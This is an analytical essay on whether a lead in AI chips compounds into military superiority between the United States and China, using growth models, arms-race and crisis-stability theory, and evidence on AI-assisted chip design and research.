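# Do hardware advantages compound in military AI competition, and do they make an arms race less stable?

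## The argument that a chip lead becomes a military lead

States are competing to develop artificial intelligence (AI) and use it in their armed forces and intelligence services. The main competitors are the United States and China. The most capable AI systems require enormous amounts of computation on chips that only a few companies make, so a state with more and better chips can build and run stronger AI, at least for a time. Many analysts in Washington also argue that a lead in chips widens on its own and ends in military superiority. If they are right, the chip trade affects the risk of war, because a state that expects to fall steadily behind may arm faster or, in the extreme case, start a war before the gap grows.

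### The chips and their makers

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models fast. A modern model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and running it means repeatedly multiplying large tables of numbers. A laptop's general-purpose processor does a few of these multiplications at a time, while an accelerator does many thousands at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are accelerators that began as chips for drawing video-game images, which takes the same kind of parallel arithmetic. Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same job.

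An accelerator's design determines how many multiplying units it has and how data move between them. Fabrication, the printing of circuits onto silicon, determines how many transistors fit on the chip and how much electricity each operation takes. It also determines how many of the chips on each wafer work, and therefore how many chips a country can have.

A fast chip wastes much of its speed if its memory is slow or its software is poor. A model's parameters are stored outside the processor and have to be moved to it. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each word it writes, at one byte apiece, and the memory delivers 4 trillion bytes a second, one user gets at most 40 words a second, however fast the processor multiplies. Operators soften this limit by serving many users on each pass through the parameters. High-bandwidth memory raises the limit by stacking memory chips right beside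 the processor and linking them to it with thousands of short connections. Software then has to divide the work among thousands of accelerators and keep them from standing idle while they wait for one another's results.

Companies in the United States and allied countries lead at every stage of AI chip production. Nvidia designs its chips and supplies CUDA, the software platform that most AI developers write for. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates the chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML that print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Janet Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at about 90 per cent and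 TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at about the same. It says ASML has a monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet machines.

China has its own supply chain. Huawei designs Ascend chips and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, fabricates them. Export rules keep ASML's best machines out of China, so SMIC prints fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which costs more and produces more defective chips.

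A state's compute is the capacity it can use to train and run AI models, which depends on the number and quality of chips. A hardware advantage is the ratio of one state's compute to another's. A state with three times as many chips as its rival, each twice as fast, has a sixfold advantage.

States need compute for two different jobs. The first is training, in which a developer runs a model over vast amounts of data and adjusts its parameters until its answers improve. Egan cites an estimate that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that the company had a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia GPUs. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work 40 per cent of the time, a run of that size on that cluster takes about three months. With chips half as fast, the developer needs six months or twice as many chips.

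Inference means running a finished model. Every copy needs its own share of chips, and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering, use more compute the longer they work. A chip shortage therefore limits how many copies of a model a state can run, as well as how good a model it can train. The limit on copies applies even to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

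### Arms races and crises

Strategists studying nuclear weapons divided the question of how a technical lead affects the risk of war into two parts. Arms-race stability exists when neither side expects to gain by building up further, so build-ups level off. Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first, even if it thinks war is near. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of superpower arms control, describes these as the two aspects of strategic stability that arms-control agreements would support.

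The reasoning behind crisis stability comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote of "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that even a peaceful state may attack if striking first brings a large advantage and war looks likely, because it expects to be attacked if it holds back. Weapons can strengthen or weaken this temptation. A 1985 study of missile defence by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described missile submarines as stabilizing to the extent that a Soviet leader could not hope to escape retaliation by destroying them at sea. Large numbers of accurate land-based missiles with several warheads each had the opposite effect, because they threatened the forces the other side would use to retaliate.

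In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) cites the Soviet build-up of 1962 as an example of an unstable arms race. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was content with a limited force of long-range missiles until he learned that Washington had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis in the summer of 1961. Fear for the survival of his forces helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba and authorize a large build-up at home. A rival may see such a build-up as preparation for attack and respond by building up its own forces.

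Stopping a race of this kind proved hard. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences, partly on the theory that a state with no defences to overcome needs fewer missiles. Yet according to *The Missile Defense "Arms Race" Myth* (2021), the number of warheads on Soviet land-based intercontinental missiles rose from about 1,500 to almost 6,000 between 1972 and 1982. We can't infer from this how many the Soviet Union would have built if the United States had expanded its missile defences, but the rise suggests that removing one motive for a build-up leaves others in place.

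One of the two kinds of stability can improve while the other worsens. The SALT I agreement of 1972 capped the number of missile launchers. The Soviet Union then developed new missiles that fell within the limits and carried several accurate warheads each. According to an official history by the US Department of Defense, a couple of hundred of these could have wiped out America's most accurate land-based missiles in a surprise attack. The race in launchers had slowed, but the reward for striking first had grown. Schelling later complained, in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2013), of a shift of interest "from the character of weapons to their numbers". Building submarines had the opposite effect. It added to both arsenals, but Acton credits survivable forces like these with doing more than anything else for crisis stability in the Cold War.

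Acton would resist the separation because he sees one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears for its forces may fire within minutes, raise their alert level within hours, or build more of them over years. His view depends on counting only build-ups driven by fear of a first strike. The wider definition used here also includes build-ups by states that hope to win.

Not every state wants a stable arms race. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that the United States might want to start a race if superior technology could give it a permanent advantage at acceptable cost. A chip lead that keeps growing would seem to offer such an advantage.

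### Five premises

The argument from chips to military superiority, and from there to the behaviour of rivals, runs through five premises.

1. Better chips give a state more compute. This holds if the two sides have similar numbers of chips and enough electricity to run them. It can fail if the state with worse chips makes up the difference in quantity, or smuggles in better ones. Egan reports that smuggling has already eroded the US lead, and that slow permitting and scarce energy hinder the building of American data centres.

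2. More compute gives better AI. The support comes from "scaling laws", the finding that a model's performance improves predictably as its developer spends more operations on training. A rival can still narrow the gap with more efficient software, or through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.

3. The lead compounds. A lead compounds when having it makes the ratio between leader and follower grow, beyond what both sides' ordinary growth would give. A tenfold advantage that is still tenfold after five years has not compounded, however much compute both sides have added in the meantime.

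4. Better AI gives military power. Egan describes a growing consensus that the leading nation in AI will "unlock powerful military and intelligence capabilities". But a model in a data centre does nothing for an army that has not learned to use it, and some weapons rely on small processors of their own.

5. A growing military lead changes what rivals do. Lindsay Rand (2023), in *Reducing Strategic Risks of Advanced Computing Technologies*, argues that a clear lead in advanced computing could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyber operations, and so feed an arms race or raise the risk of escalation in a crisis. Better data processing might also help a state to find the mobile missiles on which its opponent relies for retaliation, though she cautions that the practical extent of this is unclear.

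Any one of these premises could be false even if the others are true. If the lead does not compound, the leader still has better AI today, but its rival has no reason to expect the disadvantage to grow. If better AI brings little military power, the gap between the two countries' models could widen for years without changing the military balance. An argument with this many premises is also less likely to hold than it may seem. Someone who gives each premise a four-in-five chance, provided the earlier ones hold, should give all five together only about a one-in-three chance.

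Unlike with the other premises, a false belief can make the last premise true. No state can inspect the AI inside another's military systems. Rand points out that governments therefore have to act on perceptions, and that the mere perception that an adversary has such capabilities could be destabilizing. A rival may arm against a lead that never arrives. Much depends on what the rival thinks the leader intends. On missile defence, the Office of Technology Assessment reasoned that a large American advantage might make Soviet leaders fear a first strike and consider striking before it came, but that the same advantage should add to stability if they could be sure the United States would never strike first.

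### The dispute over a durable lead

Analysts of AI disagree mostly about the premise that the lead compounds. Egan argues that it does, because the country with the most compute can train the best models, run them at scale and carry out the experiments that lead to better methods. She expects these advantages to produce "a self-reinforcing cycle of AI development" that makes the gap ever harder to close. Before a lab releases a model, its staff can use it to run experiments and optimize the training of the next one, and with more compute they can also generate more synthetic training data. Egan extends this reasoning from companies to nations. She expects the gap to widen if current technical trends hold and export controls increasingly hinder China, but says that without a change of policy the US lead "may be short-lived".

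In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) rejects what he calls the "Durable Lead Assumption", the belief that a burst of speed gained by dropping safety rules can produce a lasting lead. He is arguing against deregulation, but he includes hardware gaps among the things supposed to make a lead last, and his evidence bears directly on them. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of competing models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. Both gaps shrank while the United States had, by an estimate he cites, roughly ten times China's AI compute.

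Abiri attributes the convergence to how easily AI knowledge spreads. The price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in under two years, developers released most of the new models of 2023 for anyone to use, and researchers take what they know from one employer to the next. However, his figures stop in early 2025, and the MMLU result may understate the gap because the best models were by then scoring near the maximum.

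Egan accepts much of this. She reports that the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability halves about every eight months, and she expects capabilities at every level to spread. She and Abiri also use the same main example. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model a little more than four months after o1 came out. Abiri takes this to show that clever algorithms can overcome hardware limits. Egan replies that following takes fewer resources than leading, and quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

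Both readings fit the facts because they concern different quantities. Test scores measure how well one copy of a model answers, not how many copies a state can run at once. A country with ten times the compute could run about ten times as many copies of the same model, even if its rival's best model were only four months behind.

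## What it means for an advantage to compound

A lead in compute can grow by one measure and stay constant by another, so people who accept the same figures can disagree about whether the lead is growing. Four common measures are the ratio between the two sides' compute, the absolute gap, the lag in years, and the difference in their models' performance.

### Four measures of one lead

Suppose country A has 10 units of compute, country B has 1, and both triple their compute every year. After two years A has 90 units and B has 9. The absolute gap has grown from 9 units to 81, but the ratio is still 10. The lag, meaning the time B needs to reach A's current level, is also unchanged at about 2.1 years, because that is how long B takes to grow tenfold if it triples every year.

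If A quadruples its compute each year while B still triples, after two years A has 160 units and B has 9, a ratio of 17.8. B then needs another 2.6 years to reach 160 units.

| Illustration | A | B | Absolute gap | Ratio | Lag (years) | Performance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, both tripling | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 2.1 | 10 |
| After two years, both tripling | 90 | 9 | 81 | 10 | 2.1 | 10 |
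| After two years, A quadrupling | 160 | 9 | 151 | 17.8 | 2.6 | 12.5 |

Growth rates like these occur in practice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled.

The last column is based on the assumption that performance rises with the logarithm of compute, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, here 10. The gap between the two countries' models then depends only on the ratio of their compute, so a constant ratio gives a constant gap. Even a large change in the ratio has a modest effect. When the ratio rises by 78 per cent, from 10 to 17.8, the gap grows by a quarter.

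The true curve may have another shape. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, reviewed studies of how performance grows with training data and found that many fit a power law and others a logarithm. Suppose a model's errors follow a power law in which each tenfold increase in compute halves them. If A has ten times B's compute and B's model gets 20 per cent of questions wrong, A's gets 10 per cent wrong. After both countries increase their compute tenfold, B's model gets 10 per cent wrong and A's gets 5 per cent wrong. The gap in test scores has shrunk from 10 points to 5, although A still has ten times the compute. Converging scores, like those Abiri reports for MMLU, are therefore weak evidence that a hardware lead is shrinking.

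AI developers often prefer to measure "loss", or how badly a model predicts text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends it for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two countries' models could therefore have the same loss but different abilities.

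The ratio is the best of the four for judging whether a lead compounds, because the absolute gap widens even when both sides grow at the same rate. A rising ratio isn't enough, though, because a lead compounds only if being ahead makes the leader grow faster. If A quadruples its compute because its government decided to spend more, A's lead has widened without compounding.

### When a lead feeds on itself

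A small growth model separates the two cases. Let A and B now stand for each country's effective compute, which is its compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Suppose that

dA/dt = kA^φ and dB/dt = kB^φ.

The left side of each equation is how fast a country's effective compute grows. The constant k is the same for both countries, and the exponent φ (phi) sets how much existing capacity helps to create more. Dividing the first equation by A gives A's percentage growth rate, kA^(φ−1). If φ is 1, this rate doesn't depend on A, so both countries grow at the same percentage rate and the ratio of their compute stays constant. If φ is below 1, the larger country grows at a lower percentage rate and the ratio shrinks. If φ is above 1, the larger country grows at a higher percentage rate and its lead compounds.

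If the starting values are again 10 and 1, the ratio falls to 4.3 after two years with φ = ½ and k = 1. With φ = 2 and k = 0.02, it rises to 16 after two years and 46 after four, and A becomes infinite at five years. Nothing real grows like that for long, so such an equation can only describe growth before energy, materials or something else runs short.

The lag, by contrast, stays constant whatever the value of φ, because B obeys the same equation as A and so follows the same path a fixed number of years later. In the example with φ = 2, the lag stays at 45 years even as the ratio explodes, so an analyst who tracked only the lag would miss the compounding.

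In the model, the cause of a widening lead also determines what the country behind needs to do to stop it from growing. If A quadruples each year while B triples, φ can still be 1, with A having a larger k. The ratio then rises by a third every year, and B can stop the rise by matching A's k. If φ is 2, B needs a k ten times as large as A's just to hold the ratio at 10, and twenty times as large if it waits until the ratio is 20.

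Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to whole economies. When two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, an eightfold difference in output stays eightfold. After artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, a country could turn output into more AI labour and use that labour to produce more output. Growth rates would then rise with the size of the economy, so an initial lead would widen. The essay's equation for this is the case φ = 2. The essay makes this argument tentatively and notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

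It also raises the objection that countries that trade extensively grow as one bloc, so a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the others if they traded among themselves. The objection applies well to chips, because the American lead already belongs to such a bloc. It depends on factories in Taiwan and South Korea and on Dutch machines.

The objection that Forethought finds most convincing is imitation. A leader has to discover new methods, while a follower can copy them. To include this in the model, add a term to B's growth:

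dB/dt = kB^φ + s(A − B).

Here s is the share of the gap that B closes each year by copying. The ratio now grows only if

k(A^(φ−1) − B^(φ−1)) > s(A/B − 1).

The left side is the extra percentage growth that A gets from being larger, and the right side is the percentage growth that B gets from copying. A's lead grows only if the left side is larger. If φ is 1, the left side is zero and any copying reduces the ratio. In that case, with s at 0.1, a tenfold lead falls to 3.8 in two years.

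If φ is 2, the condition reduces to kB > s, and the ratio can fall before it rises. Suppose k is again 0.02 and B closes 5 per cent of the gap each year (s = 0.05). At first copying has the larger effect, and the ratio falls from 10 to about 7.5 in a little over two years. By then B has grown past 2.5 units, so kB exceeds s and the ratio starts to climb. Followers may therefore catch up for a while even if leads eventually compound, so a few years of convergence don't show that leads won't compound later.

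The size of s must differ greatly between software and hardware. A rival can read about a new method, but it has to buy, smuggle or build every chip. Forethought suggests that OpenAI made o1 much easier to reproduce just by publishing a graph of how its performance rose with the compute it spent on answering. To keep s low, a government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad, since any customer who can query a model can distill it.

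A lead can also compound through several weak feedbacks that reinforce one another. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the RAND Corporation, models two economic blocs competing in AGI. Let x be the gap in the quality of their technology and z the gap in how widely they use it, both in logarithms, so that they measure ratios. In slightly simplified notation, once any initial head start has faded and if hardware is plentiful,

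dx/dt = −ux + βz and dz/dt = ρx − vz.

The rates u and v are how fast each gap erodes by itself. If u is 0.14, for example, the technology gap would halve in about five years. β is how much wider use improves the technology, for instance by producing data to learn from, and ρ is how much better technology widens use. If u and v are positive, both gaps close when uv is greater than βρ and grow without limit when it is smaller. If u is 0.14 and v is 0.2, uv is 0.028. When β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the lead fades. When they are both 0.2, βρ is 0.04 and the lead compounds, although either gap would still erode without the other.

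Sytsma also allows u to be negative, which means that better AI speeds up AI research and the technology gap widens on its own. According to a short summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, between 40 and 60 per cent of the 4,000 simulated cases ended with a hundredfold gap in income that was still widening, and 96 per cent of those involved this kind of self-improvement. These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma let β and ρ range from 0 to 1 when no historical evidence could narrow them, and different ranges would have given different shares. If catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, many of the gaps that grow without limit would instead be very large but finite. The simulations also measure income, which a state would still have to turn into military strength.

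### Wider access and a lasting lead

Even without any compounding, a leader can stay ahead while its capabilities spread to everyone else. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a chain that runs from money to performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

A developer invests i dollars in training. The price-performance of hardware, f_h, determines how many operations the money buys, and the efficiency of algorithms, f_a, determines the performance p that those operations achieve. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Training a program to label photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any fixed budget buys better performance, which helps the biggest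 spenders too.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together these gains cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year, so a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in about three and a half years. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that as the price of a capability falls, more actors have an incentive to acquire it.

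Pilz and colleagues follow three developers through this process: a very large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. The large investor is the first to train a model with a new capability. The company does so later, and the individual last. By then, the large investor has moved on to capabilities that neither of the others can afford.

In the basic version, each developer's spending is constant and all of them share every improvement in efficiency, so the lead persists but does not help the leader extend it. Real leaders have increased their spending. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leaders also share less than they did. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. Both changes widen a lead, but the extra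 spending counts as compounding only if the lead brings in the money for it.

Even published methods may help the developer with the most compute more than its rivals. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that about a decade of new methods made training about 3,360 times more efficient at the scale of the largest recent models, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient for tiny models trained with 10¹⁶ operations (GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵). If the gain grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute between those two scales, a developer with ten times the compute gains about 1.8 times as much efficiency from the same decade of research. On this rough interpolation, its effective lead would compound by about 6 per cent a year even if every method were published.

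Performance ceilings let others catch up with the leader. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute now barely improves performance on that task. A ceiling can also be practical. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled application with a fixed set of commands, which gains nothing from a model that understands rarer words.

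Tucker and colleagues point out that a small advantage near a performance ceiling can still be valuable, because one system's output may be another's input. In a task of 100 steps where any mistake causes failure, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds 37 per cent of the time. Raising its accuracy on each step to 99.9 per cent raises its success rate to 90 per cent.

Small margins matter most in zero-sum contests, where a system is valuable only if it beats an opponent's. Pilz and colleagues cite automated trading, in which a slightly faster trader can take the whole profit. A race between an attacker and a defender to find the same software flaw is similar. In these contests a constant lead may be enough to win every time, so a lead doesn't have to compound to be dangerous. In tasks with a low limit on useful performance, even a compounding lead may soon stop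 mattering.

### Converting a chip lead into time

When both sides' effective compute grows by the same factor g each year, a ratio R converts into a lag by a short formula:

lag in years = ln R / ln g.

Suppose that compute triples every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that software becomes six times as efficient each year. At these rates, if both countries share the software gains, effective compute grows eighteenfold a year. A tenfold chip lead then amounts to ln 10 / ln 18 years, or just under ten months. A twofold lead amounts to about three months, so halving a rival's compute would set it back by that much.

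| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time value of a tenfold chip lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 25 months |
| 2.5× | 7.5× | 14 months |
| 3× | 9× | 13 months |
| 6× | 18× | 10 months |

The lag is only as reliable as the estimate of software progress. The threefold rate is an older estimate. The 2.5-fold rate comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which combines one estimate for running models with three for training them, so it is only a rough guide to a lag in training. The growth rate of compute affects the lag less. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock also grew at that rate instead of tripling, the lag in the bottom row would lengthen by less than a month.

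The lag can shorten while the advantage stays the same. A has ten times B's chips in both the top and bottom rows. Faster progress lets B reach A's present level sooner, but A also advances further in that time.

The conversion assumes that both countries put the same share of their compute into their best model. If A's 10 units are spread evenly over five competing companies while B puts half of its single unit into one project, the ratio between the two largest efforts is 4 and the lag is under six months. The conversion also assumes that the two sides' software is equally good. If A's companies keep secret methods that double their efficiency, the effective ratio rises from 10 to 20 and the lag is over a year. B can shorten the lag by distilling A's models. Concentrated effort and distillation could together account for a lag as short as the one between o1 and DeepSeek's R1, even if the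 chip gap has not narrowed.

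## Whether better chips help to make better chips

Better chips could help a leader grow faster, and so make its lead compound, in four ways. They run AI that helps design the next generation of chips, and their sales pay for the research behind that generation. Developers prefer to write software for the most widely used chip, which makes that chip more useful. Researchers with more compute can run more experiments and so find better algorithms.

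### Three loops and their delays

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training data, which developers use to build better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and the improved chips run stronger AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows too.

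Each loop has a built-in delay. Developers need about three months to train a leading model. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but it takes about a year to print enough chips to match the existing stock. Building a new factory takes years.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
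| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years | 80% | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought estimates a 75 per cent chance that progress would speed up rather than peter out once AI does all the work in the software and chip technology loops, and a 90 per cent chance for all three loops together. It calls its probabilities very rough, and they leave aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

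Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the training data themselves. Chip researchers, by contrast, pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice and have to test their ideas in the physical world.

This order affects which countries gain. If the software loop is strong enough by itself, the advantage goes to whoever already has the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely companies in the United States. If progress also needs better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence through their roles in the supply chain. If it needs many more factories, China and the Gulf states have a better chance because they can expand industry quickly. An early American lead in chips is therefore most valuable if software improvements alone can advance AI a long way, and less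 valuable if progress depends on building factories.

### How much research a better chip takes

Whether a loop accelerates depends on its return, r, the number of times output doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research on chips, and the amount of AI labour rises in step with the computation a dollar buys, then when r is 1 the labour also doubles, and each doubling of research takes as long as the last. If r is ½, labour grows only 1.4-fold, and each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last. If r is 5, labour grows 32-fold, and each doubling takes a sixteenth as long as the last. In the growth model above, φ equals 2 − 1/r for a country that runs such a loop alone, so its lead compounds if r is greater than 1.

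Forethought estimates from historical data that each doubling of all inputs to hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar. That seems to put r far above the threshold. The equivalent estimate for software is only 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is why Forethought considers acceleration in software about as likely as not.

But chip companies' historical research inputs also include trial wafers, microscopes, clean rooms and test equipment, and AI multiplies only the researchers' cognitive work. A simple way to allow for this is to let research output depend on cognitive work raised to some power a, with the other inputs fixed. The return to cognitive work, r, is then 5a, so it falls to 2 if a is 0.4. If a is below 0.2, r falls below 1 and the loop slows down. Forethought thinks the return is still above 1, but its essay gives no figure.

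Even this allowance may be too generous, because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for too few experiments. If a research cycle has six months of analysis and six months of waiting for wafers and measurements, instant analysis would only double the pace. AI could raise that limit by choosing better experiments or simulating some of them, but researchers would still have to test whether the manufactured circuit works.

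The estimate of five doublings reflects past diminishing returns, but not those that chipmakers will meet as they approach physical limits. Forethought estimates that today's kind of chip can still improve about a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings. If every doubling of the research total still brought five, chipmakers would reach that limit by the time the total had grown 2.5-fold. A high return could therefore produce a short burst of progress, after which a follower has time to catch up. Only chips that approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information, could achieve the six powers of ten in the table, and nobody knows how to build those chips.

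### What AI has done for chip design

Engineers start designing a digital chip by choosing its architecture. They then write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which defines how the circuits move and process data at each step. Software turns the code into logic gates, and engineers lay these out as transistors and wires. Before "tape-out", when they send the finished design to the factory, they verify that the circuit does what they intended.

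AI now contributes to commercial chips at several of these stages. In June 2026, OpenAI and the American chip company Broadcom presented Jalapeño, an inference accelerator. According to OpenAI (2026), the two companies took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and OpenAI's own models sped up parts of the work. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that this halved the usual development time.

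The length of the project depends on when one starts counting. ServeTheHome (2026), reporting from a talk by OpenAI's engineers at the Hot Chips conference, counts the nine months from the first RTL, which would leave out earlier work on the architecture. Jon Peddie Research gives roughly 16 months and still calls this unusually fast for a company's first chip.

It is harder to tell how much of the speed came from AI. When the companies announced the chip, Tom's Hardware found it unclear whether they had used AI extensively. SemiAnalysis, a chip analysis firm, later took the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but also credited lavish spending, pragmatic decisions and an exceptionally good team. Nobody has designed the same chip again without AI, so AI's contribution can't be separated from the other causes.

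OpenAI's work with the American chip designer AMD gives a cleaner comparison because it started from circuits that AMD's engineers had already refined for years. OpenAI's models rewrote parts of the RTL for AMD's flagship GPU, and standard verification software checked that the circuits still behaved the same way. 快科技's *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the improvement at up to 14 per cent and says that about a year of engineering work was done in less than five months. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture. It measured gains of less than 10 per cent on an important block of its next flagship processor.

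The 14 per cent refers to a combined measure of power, performance and area, so it doesn't mean that the GPU runs 14 per cent faster. OpenAI has not published separate figures for the three. Even if every chip in the world gained 14 per cent more compute, the gain would equal about six weeks of growth at the 2025 rate, when the world's AI compute tripled. For now, the time that AI saves engineers probably matters more than the improvement in any one circuit.

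Other AI systems have handled parts of the chip design process. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve programs, simplified an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. Design Conductor 2.0 designed an inference accelerator from a research paper without human help. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey that describes both systems, warns that researchers have barely tested such methods on the memory systems and data paths of real AI hardware. This gap is serious because memory often limits how fast an accelerator can run a model.

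Some impressive figures for AI chip design compare AI designs with other AI designs, not with the work of human engineers. In *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design circuits for 11 tasks. When the agents first described the circuit in a more abstract language and then refined the register-transfer level (RTL) code, their designs ran 2.6 times as fast on average as those they wrote directly in RTL. The team tested the designs on reprogrammable chips, not on a finished accelerator.

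Agents differ widely in their ability to do physical layout. *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 165 tasks that required turning a list of transistors into a layout that passes physical checks and performs well in simulation. Average scores ranged from 4 to 80 out of 100 on the public tasks, and from 1 to 67 on tasks the researchers kept private. Most of the researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Chinese engineers can use AI for chip design too, so the leader widens its lead over them only to the extent that its models, tools or factories are better.

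The Jalapeño project also shows that this feedback loop is slow, because the AI that helps to design a chip is out of date by the time the chip adds much to a company's compute. According to OpenAI, earlier generations of its models helped to design the Jalapeño chip, and newer ones now help to program it. The company planned the first installations for the end of 2026.

### Revenue and software

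Revenue from chip sales can fund the development of better chips. OpenAI describes a similar cycle in its own business as a "flywheel", in which efficient infrastructure leads to better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' payments buy more infrastructure. Chip designers benefit particularly from volume, because a design costs the same however many chips they sell. If a generation costs $10 billion to develop, a company that sells 5 million chips must recover $2,000 on each, while a rival that sells 500,000 must recover $20,000. The cycle takes at least one chip generation, since the company has to design, manufacture and sell its chips before it can reinvest the profit.

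High profits also attract competitors. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own AI chips, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants to do the same. OpenAI's Jalapeño is not meant for training, so the company still depends heavily on Nvidia and others. This competition may shrink Nvidia's lead but not America's, because the money moves from one American company to another. A foreign government can weaken the loop more directly by paying for its own companies' research out of taxes, so that they don't need large sales first.

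Nvidia has a further advantage in CUDA, its software platform. Developers write for CUDA because so many customers own Nvidia chips, and customers buy Nvidia chips because so much software runs on them. Code and experience accumulate over many years, and Nvidia captures most of the gain. Programmers anywhere, including China, make Nvidia's chips more attractive when they publish useful CUDA libraries.

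AI may be loosening this hold. Every accelerator needs kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on that chip, and experts have traditionally tuned them by hand. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* says that immature software is the weak point of OpenAI's new chip, but that OpenAI is using its own models to improve the kernels and adapt competitors' models to run on it. Jon Peddie Research says that Jalapeño already runs two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. The firm also cites tests by SemiAnalysis in which Jalapeño processed more text per watt than chips from Nvidia, AMD and Google in nearly every scenario.

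A newcomer could hardly have done so well if years of accumulated software decided who wins in inference. Training may be different, and OpenAI had money and skilled engineers that few newcomers can match. Still, coding models trained on Nvidia's chips can help their owners switch to other chips, and could also help developers move to Huawei's Ascend. In that case, a hardware lead would help to weaken the software advantage that partly sustains it.

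### More compute for research

The software loop is the fastest and has the most evidence behind it. Researchers need compute to test their ideas and, increasingly, to run the AI agents that write the code and monitor the experiments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of such agents' time for every working day of human labour. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal, so the increase cannot be attributed to agents alone.

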